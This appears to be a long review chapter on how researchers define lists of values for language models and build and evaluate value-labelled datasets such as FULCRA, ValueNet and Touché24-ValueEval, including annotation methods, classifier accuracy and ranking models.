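"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations and grouped them by similarity of meaning, in several steps, into five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%.

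Huang and colleagues found a rough equivalent for every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists, though some matches are loose, such as "playfulness and humor" for Schwartz's "stimulation". But few of the human lists they examined included anything like "logical coherence". They argue that AI systems may need their own lists, and that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" probably reveals little about how it behaves.

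Collecting values this way can also turn up things nobody thought to look for. A few conversations were labeled with values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). They might have missed these with a fixed list of 10 or 36 values.

The method has limits as a source of training labels. It can only find values that Claude expresses, so it will miss any that people want but Claude lacks. Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the values fit under those three headings. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training works, but it also means the list partly reflects the training. A Claude model also did the labelling, and it may be inclined to label another Claude model's responses as helpful.

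A list of 3,307 values is also too long for most purposes. Three-quarters of the values each occur less than 0.04% of the time, and honesty is spread over "intellectual honesty", "epistemic humility", "historical accuracy" and others. Such detail is more useful for writing tests. Researchers at Anthropic later used the list to write scenarios in which a model has to choose between two values, and compared the responses of twelve leading models. They note that the list is much more fine-grained than developers' usual specifications for how a model should behave.

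Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduced the 3,307 values to 339 for a more manageable summary. A Claude model marked each of these as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Honesty is one of the strongest values at the candour end of the last axis, opposite "results orientation".

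The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes account for only 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values. It also reports that the ends of two axes, depth versus brevity and candour versus execution, are not true opposites, since both can appear in the same conversation. The axes are helpful for comparing Claude models, but as the only labels for training data they would miss most of the variation.

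### Five factors from 33 models

Psychologists have long used the lexical approach to find the dimensions of values without starting from a theory. They collect value words from dictionaries, ask people how important each one is to them, and analyse which words go together. They assume that people coin words for the differences that matter to them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach for AI in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They replaced the dictionary with text written by language models, and the human respondents with the models.

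The researchers first gathered model outputs from four existing collections. A language model broke these texts into short statements that reflect values, such as a recommendation to take a challenging course to help one's career. A second model, Kaleido, named the values behind each statement. These values and words from an earlier study made a list of 1,183 different values. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent word each time, which left 123.

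The earlier study, by Pablo Biedma and colleagues, asked models to list the words that best represent their values. Ye and colleagues consider this method unreliable because people asked such questions tend to give socially acceptable answers and may be unaware of some of their values. Ye's team found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism in the resulting list.

Next, to get a varied group of respondents, the researchers ran each of 33 models with 21 different instructions, which gave 693 "subjects". One instruction was the standard "You are a helpful assistant", and the other 20 steered the model towards particular values. They wrote one request for advice for each of the 123 values and put every request to every subject, which produced about 85,000 responses. A value evaluator then scored the responses to give each subject a score on each value.

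The last step was principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the 123 scores that capture as much of the variation between subjects as possible. If subjects that score high on equity also score high on empathy and teamwork, a single sum can summarize all three. A value's loading measures how strongly it is tied to such a sum, called a factor. The results suggested five or six factors. Ye and colleagues kept five because their scores were internally consistent, and dropped values that did not clearly belong to one of them, leaving about 90.

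| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−0.78) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (0.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (0.66) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism (0.47) |

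Risk-taking correlates positively with openness to change (0.59) and negatively with conservation (−0.69), so it largely reproduces one of the two main oppositions in Schwartz's circle of values. Rationality is the main new value, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that lists of human values include few epistemic ones.

The resemblance may partly come from the method, because the 20 steering instructions were based on Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues reply that steering a model towards power, for example, doesn't determine how power relates to self-direction. That is true, but principal component analysis picks out whatever varies most, and the instructions made the subjects vary along Schwartz's values. A value that no instruction targeted was therefore less likely to form a factor.

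For the medical letter, the five factors are no better than Schwartz's values. Honesty falls under the social responsibility factor, with a modest loading of 0.50, alongside teamwork and environmental sustainability, and privacy is not on the final list.

### The comparison with Schwartz

Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's ten values and with his four higher-order values in three tests, and concluded that theirs were better in all three.

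| Measure | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy in predicting safety | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | not tested | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | not tested | 2.13 | 2.16 |

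The first test was a confirmatory factor analysis, the method Schwartz and colleagues used to check their 19 values. The comparative fit index is 0 if a grouping explains the correlations no better than assuming all the values are unrelated, and 1 if it explains them perfectly. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so 0.68 is a poor fit too. Schwartz's groupings do slightly better on the other main index, RMSEA, which measures the error that remains after allowing for a model's complexity. Researchers usually want an RMSEA of 0.08 or less, and all three are above that.

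The test was also biased towards the five factors. Instead of Schwartz's own items, Ye and colleagues used the words from their own system, which they had selected for fitting the five factors, and had a program assign each word to the Schwartz value closest in meaning. A poor fit to Schwartz's values could therefore mean that the program sorted the words badly. They followed good practice by building their factors on half of the data and testing them on the other half. But if they split the data at random, the same 33 models would appear in both halves, so the test would not show that the factors hold for new models.

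In the second test, a simple classifier used only two models' value scores to predict which model was safer. All three lists did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they carry real information about safety. The five factors scored six points higher than Schwartz's four groups, but results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlap widely. Schwartz's ten values did worse than his four groups, although they are more detailed. With so few models to learn from, a classifier with more inputs can easily pick up accidental patterns, so a list's score may depend as much on its length as on its quality.

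For the third test, Ye and colleagues trained a model towards a target profile using each list in turn, with BaseAlign, the training method of Yao and colleagues. Compared with Schwartz's ten values, the five factors improved harmlessness by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.03, but the researchers give no error ranges for either. Yao and colleagues' original version, which also used Schwartz's values, had scored −1.52 for harmlessness. Ye and colleagues raised that to −1.40 with the same values by using a different value evaluator, a new target and some changes to the training. These adjustments improved harmlessness almost as much as the change of list did.

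They also argue that their 123 value words cover more than Schwartz's ten values. In 512 real conversations, they found at least six of their values in every conversation, while Schwartz's values covered 93% of them. But a list of 123 labels will nearly always cover more than a list of ten, and their method found an average of 48 values per conversation, which suggests that its threshold for detecting a value is rather low.

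Even a clear win would not have shown that these are the right labels for training. Principal component analysis finds the ways in which models differ. If every model were equally honest, honesty could not form a factor, however much people cared about it. The study's results also illustrate the gap between describing models and choosing goals for them. In the safety test, self-competence was the factor most strongly associated with *less* safe models, yet the target that the researchers derived from people's preferences between responses set self-competence to the maximum.

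Schwartz's list has a practical advantage over the newer ones because researchers have decades of data on how people score on it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, which people in many countries also answer, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values to compare the models with humans. No comparable human data exist for rationality or self-competence as Ye and colleagues define them.

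Developers can use more than one list. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for steering models, works with several theories, including Schwartz's and Moral Foundations Theory. A simpler option is to keep Schwartz's ten values for comparison with people and add separate labels for honesty and privacy. The developer would then need data to learn how these two relate to the ten, because the value circle makes no prediction about them as separate values.

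## Building a dataset labelled with values

Once researchers have chosen a list of values, they need text correctly labelled with those values, because a value evaluator learns mainly from examples. They have to decide whose text to use, what a label records, and who does the labelling.

### Scenarios and arguments written by people

In *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) labelled 21,374 short descriptions of everyday situations with Schwartz's ten values. They wanted to build chatbots that talk in keeping with a persona. They found the situations by searching an existing database of social behaviour for keywords from Schwartz's definitions and for related words.

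Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then judged each situation against a single value. They saw the definition of benevolence, for instance, and answered "yes" (+1), "no" (−1) or "unrelated" (0). Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a qualification test. Four workers judged each situation, and the researchers kept it only if at least three agreed.

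This rule gives cleaner labels but removes the situations that people read differently, which a developer might most want to know about. In an alternative version of the dataset, Qiu and colleagues kept some of the disputed situations and marked them "unrelated", which treats a disagreement about a value as if the value were absent. Each label also covers only one of the ten values, so it can't show that an action serves one value at the expense of another.

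Johannes Kiesel and colleagues labelled arguments instead. Their collection, Webis-ArgValues-22, had 5,270 arguments, 95% of them from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 9,324. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a mark for whether the premise supports or attacks the conclusion. One premise in favour of economic sanctions is that they provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. It is labelled with societal security and universalism.

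Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered 54 yes/no questions about it, one for each value item, such as "have privacy" or "be just". The items belong to 20 categories, which are Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity. Thirteen workers answered all 774,360 questions about the new arguments, an average of nearly 60,000 each. A program then combined the three sets of answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed more reliable.

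Some of the new arguments came from an Indian website, an online platform for debating the future of Europe and a collection of Islamic texts. But 79% of the final dataset came from a single source, a set of arguments that crowdworkers had written about 71 controversial topics. All the annotators had a Western background, so the labels on the Islamic texts show how Westerners read them. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues say that none of the parts is representative of the culture it came from.

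### The case for labelling what models write

Yao and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on these collections. The collections contain text written by people, whereas alignment requires judging the output of models. They also cover everyday discussions, while developers worry about more specialised dangers. The second reason is strong, since a classifier trained on arguments about sanctions has had few examples that resemble a chatbot's instructions for staging an insurance fraud.

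More recent evidence gives the first reason some support. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human debates on 60 topics, taken from a collection of Chinese competitive debates, with debates that five AI systems generated on the same topics. An automatic labeller estimated how much of each turn appealed to each of Schwartz's ten values. The human debates drew on 4.9 values on average and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearer within single turns, where people concentrated on a few values and the AI systems spread their appeals more widely. Li and colleagues also showed pairs of debates to 120 university debaters, without revealing the sources, and asked which debate in each pair kept to a more focused core of values. When a pair included a human debate, the debaters chose it 74% of the time.

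A value evaluator trained only on human text could therefore encounter a mixture of values in a model's responses that differs from its training data. The difference may be larger or smaller for chatbots, though, because a reply to a request for help is very different from a debate.

### From value items to ten numbers

To build their dataset, FULCRA, Yao and colleagues labelled about 20,000 model responses to about 16,000 questions. They took 8,000 questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety training, and 1,700 from a project on trustworthy language models. Most of these are adversarial questions, written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 wrote the other 6,000. The responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and several others, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. For some questions, the dataset includes two Alpaca responses and marks the one people preferred.

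The labels are based on the list of 58 value items, because concrete items are easier to judge than broad values. Each item gets +1, −1 or 0, as in the value vectors. GPT-4's instructions included only 54 of the items. The researchers dropped "meaning in life", "self-respect" and "inner harmony", which do not belong to any one basic value, and "wisdom" is also missing.

In one worked example from those instructions, a parent asks how to put a tracker on their daughter's phone, and the model recommends an app and explains how to install it. This response opposes "be independent", "have freedom of action" and "have privacy", and it supports "have family security". In terms of the ten basic values, it opposes self-direction and supports security.

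This example is easy to convert because the three items under self-direction all have the same sign. But a response that endorses an armed uprising against an unjust government could support "social justice" and oppose "a world at peace", which both belong to universalism. Yao and colleagues don't explain how they combine items that disagree, and a single number for universalism cannot record both the support and the opposition.

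The conversion also loses information about strength. GPT-4 could mark a value as "relevant, not a major focus", "important" or "of supreme importance", but the final labels have only one positive grade. A response that treats security as important and one that puts security above everything else both get +1.

Researchers also have to decide which basic value each item belongs to. FULCRA puts humility and acceptance of one's lot under conformity, while Schwartz's 1992 list had them under tradition. A response that praises humility therefore counts towards a different value in FULCRA than it would under Schwartz's list. The change also leaves tradition with only two items, respecting traditions and holding a religious faith.

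### Five prompts and a vote

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 label each response five times, with a different prompt each time. They asked for all the relevant items at once in the first prompt, split the items into two groups in the second, and went through them one by one in the third. In the fourth, they told GPT-4 to act as an expert in psychology and sociology, and in the fifth, they changed the order of the items. Every prompt included human-written definitions and examples, and an instruction to reason step by step.

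The majority label for each value becomes the final one. To measure how much the five annotations disagree, the researchers calculate a score, θ:

θ = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

Here d₁ is the distance between the first annotation and the majority labels, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels for each of the ten values. A response goes to human reviewers if θ is greater than 0.8.

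Suppose a user has found a wallet, and the model suggests handing it in to the police so the owner can get it back. The five annotations might look like this, with 0 for all the values not shown:

| Prompt | Benevolence | Conformity | Security | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| One by one | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert role | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
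| New order | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| **Majority** | **+1** | **+1** | **0** | |

The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, so the majority labels go straight into the dataset.

Now suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to tour with a band, and the model encourages it:

| Prompt | Self-direction | Stimulation | Achievement | Security | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
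| Two groups | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One by one | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Expert role | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| New order | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Majority** | **+1** | **+1** | **0** | **−1** | |

This time the score is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.0, and the response goes to review.

The limit of 0.8 is lenient enough to admit a response without review even when GPT-4's labels disagree on whether it supports or opposes a value. Suppose GPT-4 labels a response as supporting security under three prompts and opposing it under two, with all other labels the same. The distances are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which give a score of exactly 0.8, so the response enters the dataset as supporting security and no reviewer sees it.

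The score adds up differences across all ten values, so a response that involves many values is more likely to go to review than one that involves a single value, even if GPT-4's labels are equally inconsistent for each value. The score also can't detect consistent mistakes. If GPT-4 mislabels hedonism the same way under all five prompts, θ is 0.

The three reviewers each had at least a master's degree in psychology or a related field and had studied Schwartz's theory. They corrected GPT-4's majority labels and settled the final labels by consensus. Seeing GPT-4's label first saves time, but it probably also makes reviewers more likely to accept it.

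Each reviewer earned $14 an hour and could check 25 to 30 responses in that time. Having three people check all 20,000 responses would have taken 2,000 to 2,400 hours and cost around $30,000. A large company could afford that, but most university groups could not. Labelling from scratch would presumably take longer than checking.

### Questions for neglected values

Adversarial questions mostly involve values that concern other people and society. Answers to questions about drugs, weapons or fraud usually support or oppose security, conformity and benevolence, and rarely involve hedonism or stimulation.

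Some values are rare in the earlier collections too. In the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues collected, "be just" applies to 24%, "have pleasure" to 3.3% and "be humble" to 1.3%. A classifier that never detected "have pleasure" would still be correct on that value for almost 97% of the arguments.

People seldom mention pleasure when they argue about sanctions or try to get a chatbot to misbehave, but that doesn't mean they rarely care about it. The same people ask chatbots for recipes and holiday ideas, where pleasure matters a great deal.

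Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 15 topics for each value, such as "Leisure Activities" for hedonism and "Adventure and Risk-Taking" for stimulation. They then combined a random topic with a point of view and a format, and GPT-4 wrote a question to match. In some questions the user described their own problem or someone else's, and in others they asked the model to play a character. The formats included hypothetical scenarios, unfinished stories and choices between two options. For example, GPT-4 was given the topic of work-life balance, a third-person view and a choice, and wrote a question about whether someone should take a well-paid job with long hours or a lower-paid one with more free time.

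These questions cover decisions that safety datasets leave out, and none has an obviously harmful answer. A response that recommends the free time and one that recommends the money could both be safe but express different values. Without examples like this, an evaluator could learn to treat values and safety as the same thing.

The method also distorts the data. The researchers chose these formats because models tend to answer with neutral descriptions and avoid questions about themselves, so the responses may show models taking sides more often than they do in ordinary use. The questions also come from definitions of the values, which usually makes it easy to tell which value a question is about. A real user might ask for a good restaurant near the station without saying anything about enjoying life.

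Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the questions, some of the responses and the first draft of every label, so its interpretation of hedonism shaped both the examples and how they were labelled. Using different models for these tasks, or collecting some of the questions from real users, would have reduced this problem.

The added questions may not have been used to train the value evaluator, where they were most needed. According to the paper's main text, the evaluator was trained only on Alpaca's responses to BeaverTails questions, but an appendix describes splitting the whole dataset for training and testing.

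### Beyond safe and unsafe

Two of FULCRA's responses to "How much do hitmen cost?" show what the value labels add. One gives a price range, and the other warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and suggests getting help if the user is in danger.

| | Warning and offer of help | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Usual safety label | Safe | Unsafe |
| Achievement | 0 | +1 |
| Security | +1 | −1 |
| Conformity | +1 | −1 |
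| Benevolence | +1 | 0 |
| Other six values | 0 | 0 |

A developer can see from these labels that the warning shows concern for the user as well as obeying the law. A bare refusal might get +1 for conformity and 0 for benevolence, but a safety label would not distinguish it from the warning.

The +1 for achievement makes more sense given that Yao and colleagues describe a model as aligned with achievement when it completes its task successfully. They found this value more often than security, conformity or benevolence in responses to adversarial questions. In FULCRA, achievement therefore seems to mean roughly "did what the user asked", which is useful to know about a response but isn't quite the value Schwartz measures in people.

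The labels for the price range also don't reflect the harm to the victim. The response is labelled as opposing rules and safety, but it gets 0 for both benevolence and universalism, although murder is hard to reconcile with caring about anyone's welfare. Because −1 is the lowest possible label, a response that arranged the killing could get the same ten labels as one that only named a price, so developers still need a separate measure of how much harm a response could do.

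Value labels may be more useful for problems that aren't on any safety list. In another of the paper's examples, a user says their boss has told them to work extra at the weekend, and they plan to work hard. The model praises them and offers efficiency tips. The paper classes this as workplace manipulation and labels it as supporting achievement and opposing self-direction and security. A conventional safety label would probably miss this, though it may not be a problem. The user may be under unfair pressure or may just want to catch up with the team, and the conversation is too short to tell which.

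### Experts and political texts

Scharfbillig and colleagues relied on people for the whole process. Between May 2023 and April 2024, 66 annotators with research experience in values labelled news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, including Bulgarian and Turkish. The dataset contains 2,648 texts and 74,231 sentences, with labels for the 19 refined values. It is also known as Touché24-ValueEval.

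The annotators trained on flashcards of increasing difficulty and all practised on the same political speech. Most texts had two annotators, who worked independently, but 12% had only one. When two annotators disagreed, one of 21 curators decided, using written guidelines and earlier decisions. The heads of the language groups met every week to discuss hard cases. People read every text in this dataset, whereas FULCRA's reviewers saw only the responses that GPT-4 had labelled inconsistently.

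The annotators also recorded whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. This may look like FULCRA's +1 and −1, but it is different. Take the invented sentence "Cuts to the fire service put families at risk." The writer clearly cares about security, and the sentence describes a threat to it. The four datasets would probably label it for security as follows:

| Dataset | What the label records | Label for security |
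|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | How the situation affects the value | −1 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Whether the argument appeals to the value | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | Whether the response supports or opposes the value | +1 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | Whether the text shows the value as attained or constrained | Constrained |

A developer who merged these datasets and converted "constrained" to −1 would teach an evaluator that warning about a danger opposes security. The mistake would affect many sentences, because security is the only basic value the annotators marked as constrained more often than attained.

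Earlier research suggested that only about a third of texts contain identifiable values. Because experts are expensive, Scharfbillig and colleagues had the heads of the language groups pick articles that seemed likely to contain values instead of choosing articles at random. The corpus therefore can't be used to estimate how often the news expresses values. The annotators also concentrated on the main value in each sentence, so the data contain few of the conflicts between values that FULCRA records.

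Rare values remained a problem even with hired experts. Societal security is the most common label, and hedonism, humility and tradition are the least common, as one would expect in political texts. A few examples of one type can also change what a rare label seems to mean. Hedonism and tradition are far apart on the value circle, yet tradition is 2.4 times as common in sentences that express hedonism as in the corpus overall. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to passages about traditional festivals and national celebrations. An evaluator trained on these sentences could learn to associate pleasure with traditional customs.

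Classifiers also tend to miss rare values because they normally report a value only when they estimate its probability at more than 50%, which they seldom do for values with few training examples. *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, which used an English translation of this corpus, found that choosing a better cut-off improved detection more than adding context, word lists or topics did. Developers can adjust the cut-off after training without new data, but this cannot teach a model about kinds of pleasure that never appear in its examples.

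## How reliable value labels are

A value evaluator learns from its labels, including their mistakes. If labellers regularly label concern for strangers as kindness to friends, the evaluator will too, and developers will pass the error on to any model they train with it. Identifying which value a text expresses is hard for both people and language models, and harder than some datasets' own quality checks suggest.

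### Showing people the label

To check FULCRA's labels, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators label 200 responses from scratch. GPT-4 was up to 90% consistent when given the same prompt again and about 75% consistent across different prompts, making it at least as consistent as the humans.

Consistency can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time, though. The percentages also don't seem to be corrected for chance agreement. Most responses have nothing to do with tradition, for instance, so two labellers who nearly always mark it 0 will nearly always agree.

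Next, three experts reviewed GPT-4's majority labels. They unanimously accepted more than 85% of the labels on responses where GPT-4's five annotations mostly agreed, and 75% on the rest. About 92% of the labels in the first group were accepted by at least one expert. The disagreement score θ therefore picks out the more doubtful labels. But the first group goes into the dataset without review, and up to 15% of its labels were rejected by at least one expert.

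Accepting a label is also weaker evidence of its reliability than producing the same label independently. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to water a neighbour's plants. A reviewer who sees the label "supports conformity" may accept it, because neighbours expect such favours. The same reviewer might also have accepted "no connection with conformity", because both labels are defensible.

Yao and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with each other notably more once they had seen GPT-4's labels. They count this as a benefit, but agreement would also rise if the annotators were all drifting towards GPT-4's suggestions. A stronger test would compare GPT-4's labels with the ones people wrote unaided. Yao and colleagues had both sets for the 200 responses, but they report only how consistent each set was.

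### A thousand Russian texts

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, selected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two of their twelve annotators read each text and, without seeing its label, independently chose the one value it expresses most clearly. The annotators had definitions and examples of all ten values.

The researchers compared these choices with reference labels that two language models had agreed on. Both models had labelled 43,165 candidate texts, choosing the same main value for only 34% of them. From those, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, capping how many came from any one source. More than four-fifths of the final set are texts on sensitive topics or messages that an earlier project had classed as inappropriate. These are unusually clear examples for the models, so ordinary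 text is probably harder to label.

Even so, both annotators chose the reference label for only 61% of the texts. At least one of them chose it for 95%, which is close to FULCRA's 92%. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

For 13 texts, both annotators chose the same value, but not the reference value. For 339, only one annotator chose the reference value. This suggests that few reference labels are clearly wrong, and that most disagreement comes from texts that people can reasonably read in more than one way.

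FULCRA's three reviewers unanimously accepted over 85% of the confident labels they saw. In the Russian study, only 61% of the labels, which were hidden from the annotators, matched both annotators' choices. The tasks differ, since FULCRA's reviewers judged each value separately and the Russian annotators had to pick one of ten. But if seeing a label makes people more likely to accept it, we would expect FULCRA's rate to be higher.

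Chetvergov and colleagues then gave the texts to 20 language models. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time, and one of their top three choices did 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference label on 86% of texts, while 78% of the human judgements matched it. Since language models chose the reference labels, this agreement may only mean that models tend to read texts alike.

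The 20 models were given the names of the ten values but no definitions, which probably lowered their accuracy somewhat. In tests for *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, a prompt with a one-line definition of each value raised the scores of three out of four small language models, one by two-thirds, but lowered the score of the fourth.

### Errors that run one way

Of the 20 models' 6,153 wrong labels, 51% were neighbours of the right value on the circle, compared with the 24% expected if each model had scattered the same wrong labels at random. Another 6% were opposites of the right value. Many of the errors are therefore mild, but in several of the most common ones, models mistake one value for another much more often than the reverse.

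| Reference value | Models' label | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues looked for the causes of labeling errors in 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. The models tended to label concern for everyone as care for particular people. For example, "No child should go without treatment because of where they live" could be labeled as looking after sick children. The models also confused rules with the safety they bring, and inherited customs with obedience.

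Suppose a developer has 10,000 texts, 1,000 for each value, and these models label them at their average rates. The universalism and benevolence texts would come out roughly like this:

| | Labelled universalism | Labelled benevolence | Another label or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 universalism texts | 475 | 295 | 230 |
| 1,000 benevolence texts | 29 | 818 | 153 |

Texts about the other eight values would add about 66 universalism labels, for a total of about 570, compared with at least 1,113 benevolence labels. The developer would conclude that benevolence is twice as common as universalism, although the same number of texts are about each.

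Most of the universalism labels (83%) would be correct. The benevolence labels are a larger problem, because up to 27% of them would be on universalism texts. An evaluator trained on these labels would learn to classify a plea for equal rights as benevolence, which means kindness to people close by. A developer who wanted a model to care about strangers as much as about friends could not reliably use this evaluator to check whether it did.

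Merging the ten values into the four higher-order values removes confusion between universalism and benevolence, because both belong to self-transcendence. It also raises the models' accuracy from 68% to 82%. But the merged labels still overstate openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understate conservation by 3.0.

Individual models differ widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake on 66% of the stimulation texts. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than unrelated ones, so a developer can't assume that a model's error rates will hold for its successor.

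### Nineteen values in single sentences

Ordinary text is harder to label than the Russian texts, each of which had one main value that someone had already judged to be there. In the corpus of news and manifestos that Scharfbillig and colleagues built, a program has to decide which of 19 values, if any, each sentence expresses, and about half of the sentences express none.

Researchers usually score this task with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds):

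F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers calculate an F1 score for each value and average these scores to get macro-F1, so humility counts as much as societal security even though humility is far rarer.

The best system in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, which averaged the outputs of three trained classifiers, reached a macro-F1 of 0.332. A system with precision and recall both at that level would miss two-thirds of the true labels, and two-thirds of the labels it gave would be wrong. For comparison, marking every value in every sentence would score about 0.06.

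The study also tested whether a program can tell that a sentence expresses any value at all. The program's F1 score was 0.73, and the researchers conclude that programs can learn to do this reliably. However, 51% of the test sentences express a value, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67.

Rare values generally scored worse. The average F1 was 0.24 for values found in less than 2% of sentences, compared with 0.40 for those found in more than 4%. But the best score, 0.58, was for the protection of nature, which appears in only 2% of sentences. Writers who care about nature use words like "climate" and "conservation", so a classifier needs few examples to learn to recognize this value. Autonomy of action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.22 because it has no similarly distinctive words. More examples would probably help with humility, which is rare and hard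 to spot, but may do little for autonomy.

*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests whether surrounding text or a larger model helps, using the same corpus. The table gives the macro-F1 scores and each model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

| Model | Sentence only | Up to two sentences either side | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
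| DeBERTa-v3-base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

The researchers trained the two DeBERTa classifiers on this corpus, and both did best when given the full document. In one example, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to keep up its living standards. A classifier labeled the sentence as caring for others when given nothing else, but correctly labeled it as societal security when also given the rest of the article and two short notes about values.

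The three general language models worked from one-line definitions, without training or examples, and all of them did worse when given the full document, some only slightly. Larger models did not reliably do better in either group. The general models date from 2024 and 2025, and a few labelled examples might have changed their results, so the table doesn't show what a leading model could do now.

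Short notes about the values helped more consistently than context did. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 notes containing definitions, labelling advice and contrasts between similar values. Adding the two notes closest in meaning to the input improved every score in the table, by 0.013 to 0.030. Gemma needed notes that suited the sentence. The smaller DeBERTa, a trained classifier, did almost as well with notes picked at random, so it apparently benefited from having definitions in its input even when they didn't suit the sentence.

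The best result with context and notes was 0.314. *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, another study by the same researchers, had reached 0.315 from the sentence alone, using a different version of DeBERTa and different training settings. These choices can evidently matter as much as adding context and notes.

Some of the errors in both studies may be reasonable readings. A sentence about solidarity with a particular group could express either caring or a concern for equality, and a classifier that picks the one the annotators didn't choose is marked wrong. After allowing for how common each value is, the researchers found that classifiers mixed up values close together on the circle more often than distant ones, though the tendency was weaker than in the Russian study.

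### Ranking instead of rating

Labels of +1, 0 and −1 don't record how strongly a text supports a value, so researchers who want to know this often ask a language model for a rating, for example from −10 (strongly opposes) to 10 (strongly supports). *VALUEFLOW* had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each value. The models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases.

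Models agree more about which of two texts supports a value more strongly. The team therefore had five models compare texts in pairs, with about 30 comparisons for each text in turn, and converted the results into scores with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. It assigns each text an intensity, θ. The probability of ranking k texts in the order 1, 2, …, k, from most to least supportive, is

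P = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ [ e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θⱼ₊₁ + … + e^θₖ) ]

Each text's chance of coming first is proportional to e^θ. The same rule then decides second place among the remaining texts, and so on.

Take three texts about benevolence. In A, someone sits with a sick friend all night. In B, someone lends a colleague an umbrella, and in C, someone buys an umbrella. If their intensities are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order A, B, C is

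e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

The reverse order has a probability of only 0.02.

In practice, researchers know the rankings and use a program to estimate the intensities, by finding the values of θ that make the observed rankings most probable. If the models rank A above B in 73% of comparisons, B above C in 73% and A above C in 88%, the best fit puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. For two texts, the formula is the one that reward models use for preference pairs.

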